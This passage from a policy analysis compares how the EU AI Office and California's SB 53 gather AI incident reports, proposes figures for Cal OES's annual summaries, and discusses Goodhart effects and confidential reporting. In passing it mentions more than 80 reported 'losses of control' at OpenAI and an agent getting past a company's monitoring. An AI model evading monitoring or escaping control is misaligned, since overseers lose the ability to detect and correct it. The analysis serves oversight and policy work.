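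| Checkable share | Unknown. Researchers gave most large developers' training-data summaries low grades | Unknown for current legal frameworks. Earlier versions were mostly vague |
| Promises kept | Unknown | Unknown. Watchdog's allegations against OpenAI, disputed; no ruling |
| First-notice share | Unknown. One notice known, from OpenAI; date not public | Unknown. No incident filing known |
| Answers to formal requests | OpenAI and Anthropic replied; completeness unknown. Other providers: unknown | No general right to answers under SB 53. State alleges OpenAI withheld details from a subpoena; OpenAI says it cooperated |
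| Claims checked | Unknown. No compulsory evaluation announced; EU cybersecurity agency testing two models | Unknown. No check under SB 53 known |
| Corrections and penalties | No fine or order announced. Informal corrections: unknown | No known SB 53 penalty. One lawsuit under older laws, 118 days after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face attack |

"Unknown" here means unknown to the public. The AI Office could probably fill in several of the European entries quickly, since it knows, for example, when OpenAI's notice arrived. If the notice came before 21 July, when OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility, the office may have learned something from it that the public didn't yet know. If it came later, the duty to report didn't give the office the most important fact any sooner than the public got it.

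Officials release some of this information, but haphazardly. The Commission confirmed the August requests at a press briefing, according to TIC's en la Web. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, discussed the requests about the break-ins at a summit in Dublin, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Such remarks show that the Commission used a power at least once, but they don't provide a total to compare with next year's.

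The EU does better in the table on answers and checks because its law gives the regulator a right to both. California obtained the most striking figure, OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control, through an investigation under general state law. That is evidence that the state can get information from one company it suspects of wrongdoing, but not that SB 53 gives it routine access to information from the others.

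### What California's 2027 summaries could add

Cal OES must start producing annual reports on 1 January 2027. Each will contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents the office has reviewed since the previous report. The text on CounselStack doesn't say when in the year a report is due, so the first may not appear in January.

A report of several incidents that the press had never mentioned would be the best evidence yet that SB 53 gives the state new information. A report of zero would show that California received no incident reports under the law in the year of the Hugging Face attack, but because the reporting categories are so narrow, it would be only weak evidence about whether developers are hiding reportable incidents.

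A total count of incident reports could also mislead, because the act doesn't require Cal OES to separate developers' reports, which it must review, from the public's, which it may review. A total of six incidents would mean the reporting duty was working if the companies involved had reported them, but nearly the opposite if only members of the public had.

Four extra figures would make the summary much more useful:

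- how many incidents developers reported, and how many came only from the public;
- how many the state already knew about when the report arrived;
- how many days developers took to report after discovering an incident;
- how many involved a company's internal use of its own model.

The form already covers internal use, so collecting that figure would take no extra work. The act bars Cal OES from including anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but a total seems unlikely to do so. The larger gap is that Cal OES can leave the internal-use summaries out of the report entirely.

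States' incident counts can be compared once New York and Illinois publish their own summaries. If New York counts nine incidents in a year and California counts two, someone should find out why. Likely explanations would include different readings of the law and missing reports.

A rise in reported incidents over several years wouldn't necessarily be bad news, because developers may have become better at finding incidents or more willing to report them.

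### Can measuring make disclosure worse?

People who know how they will be judged tend to improve the score, sometimes at the expense of what it was supposed to measure, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. A developer could raise its filing rate with empty documents, its checkable share with meaningless numbers, and its rate of kept promises by making only easy ones. It could raise its first-notice score by reporting every trivial anomaly, leaving Cal OES to find the serious ones. Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to decide how to sort incident information, and many defensive reports would make that sorting harder.

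Regulators can distort their own figures too. An office that wants to show many corrections may pursue missing documents, which are easy to prove, and neglect a dangerous test that would take a year to investigate. Shen and colleagues warn that enforcing disclosure can draw resources away from policing worse conduct, citing a study of restaurant hygiene grades. The AI Office and Cal OES are both small enough for this to be a serious concern.

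These risks are a good reason not to combine the seven measurements into a single score or reward companies for reaching a target. It is safer to publish figures side by side when gaming one makes another worse. A developer that deletes promises to improve its record will show a falling number of promises. One that answers quickly but incompletely will do well on speed and badly on completeness. Random checks also help, because a company can't prepare only for the questions it expects.

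Without measurements, a regulator can miss failures in its own complaint system. The New York City department that oversees hiring algorithms relied on complaints and received very few, and state auditors later found that the city's hotline had failed to pass on most of their test calls. With a dated log of calls, the city would have found the problem much earlier. Most of the measurements here need little more than such a log, so they would add only modest work for a regulator. The exceptions are the measurements of promises kept and claims checked, which require skilled people to examine records and models.

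California can't easily impose better measurement on developers without new legislation. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General write rules, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the final act replaced this power with recommendations from the Department of Technology. Cal OES could still publish better figures about its own work.

### The case for keeping some filings secret

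Secrecy can keep attackers from learning how an agent got past a company's monitoring, and it can make engineers more candid about what went wrong.

Other industries have tried to get this candour while keeping some of the public benefit. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares nine examples from safety-critical industries on features such as anonymity, thresholds and whether a regulator runs the system. In American aviation, pilots and controllers can send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports, so airlines can learn from a mistake without knowing who made it.

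The aviation system also shows the drawbacks of voluntary, confidential reporting. Because people choose whether to report, NASA cautions that its totals can't show how often a problem occurs. A regulator also can't use anonymous reports to calculate a company's filing rate or compare its promises with its conduct. A voluntary, anonymous channel is therefore useful alongside a mandatory one but can't adequately replace it.

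Even anonymous statistics about frontier AI may identify a company. If only five to eight companies have to file and one has just had a famous accident, readers will guess which company accounts for the single incident in a table. Cal OES could reduce this problem by publishing figures after a delay, or by giving a range when the number is very small. It could publish the total numbers of filings due and received without these precautions.

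Regulators could also let a few outsiders check what the public can't see. According to Uuk, the AI Office briefed the AI Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement activities in November; the forum's leaders come from a civil-society group and an AI company. A briefing is a weaker check than an audit because the office decides what to say. A state auditor or a small group with security clearance could instead inspect the regulator's log and confirm the published totals without releasing any filings. That would make it much harder for a regulator to hide that it had received none.
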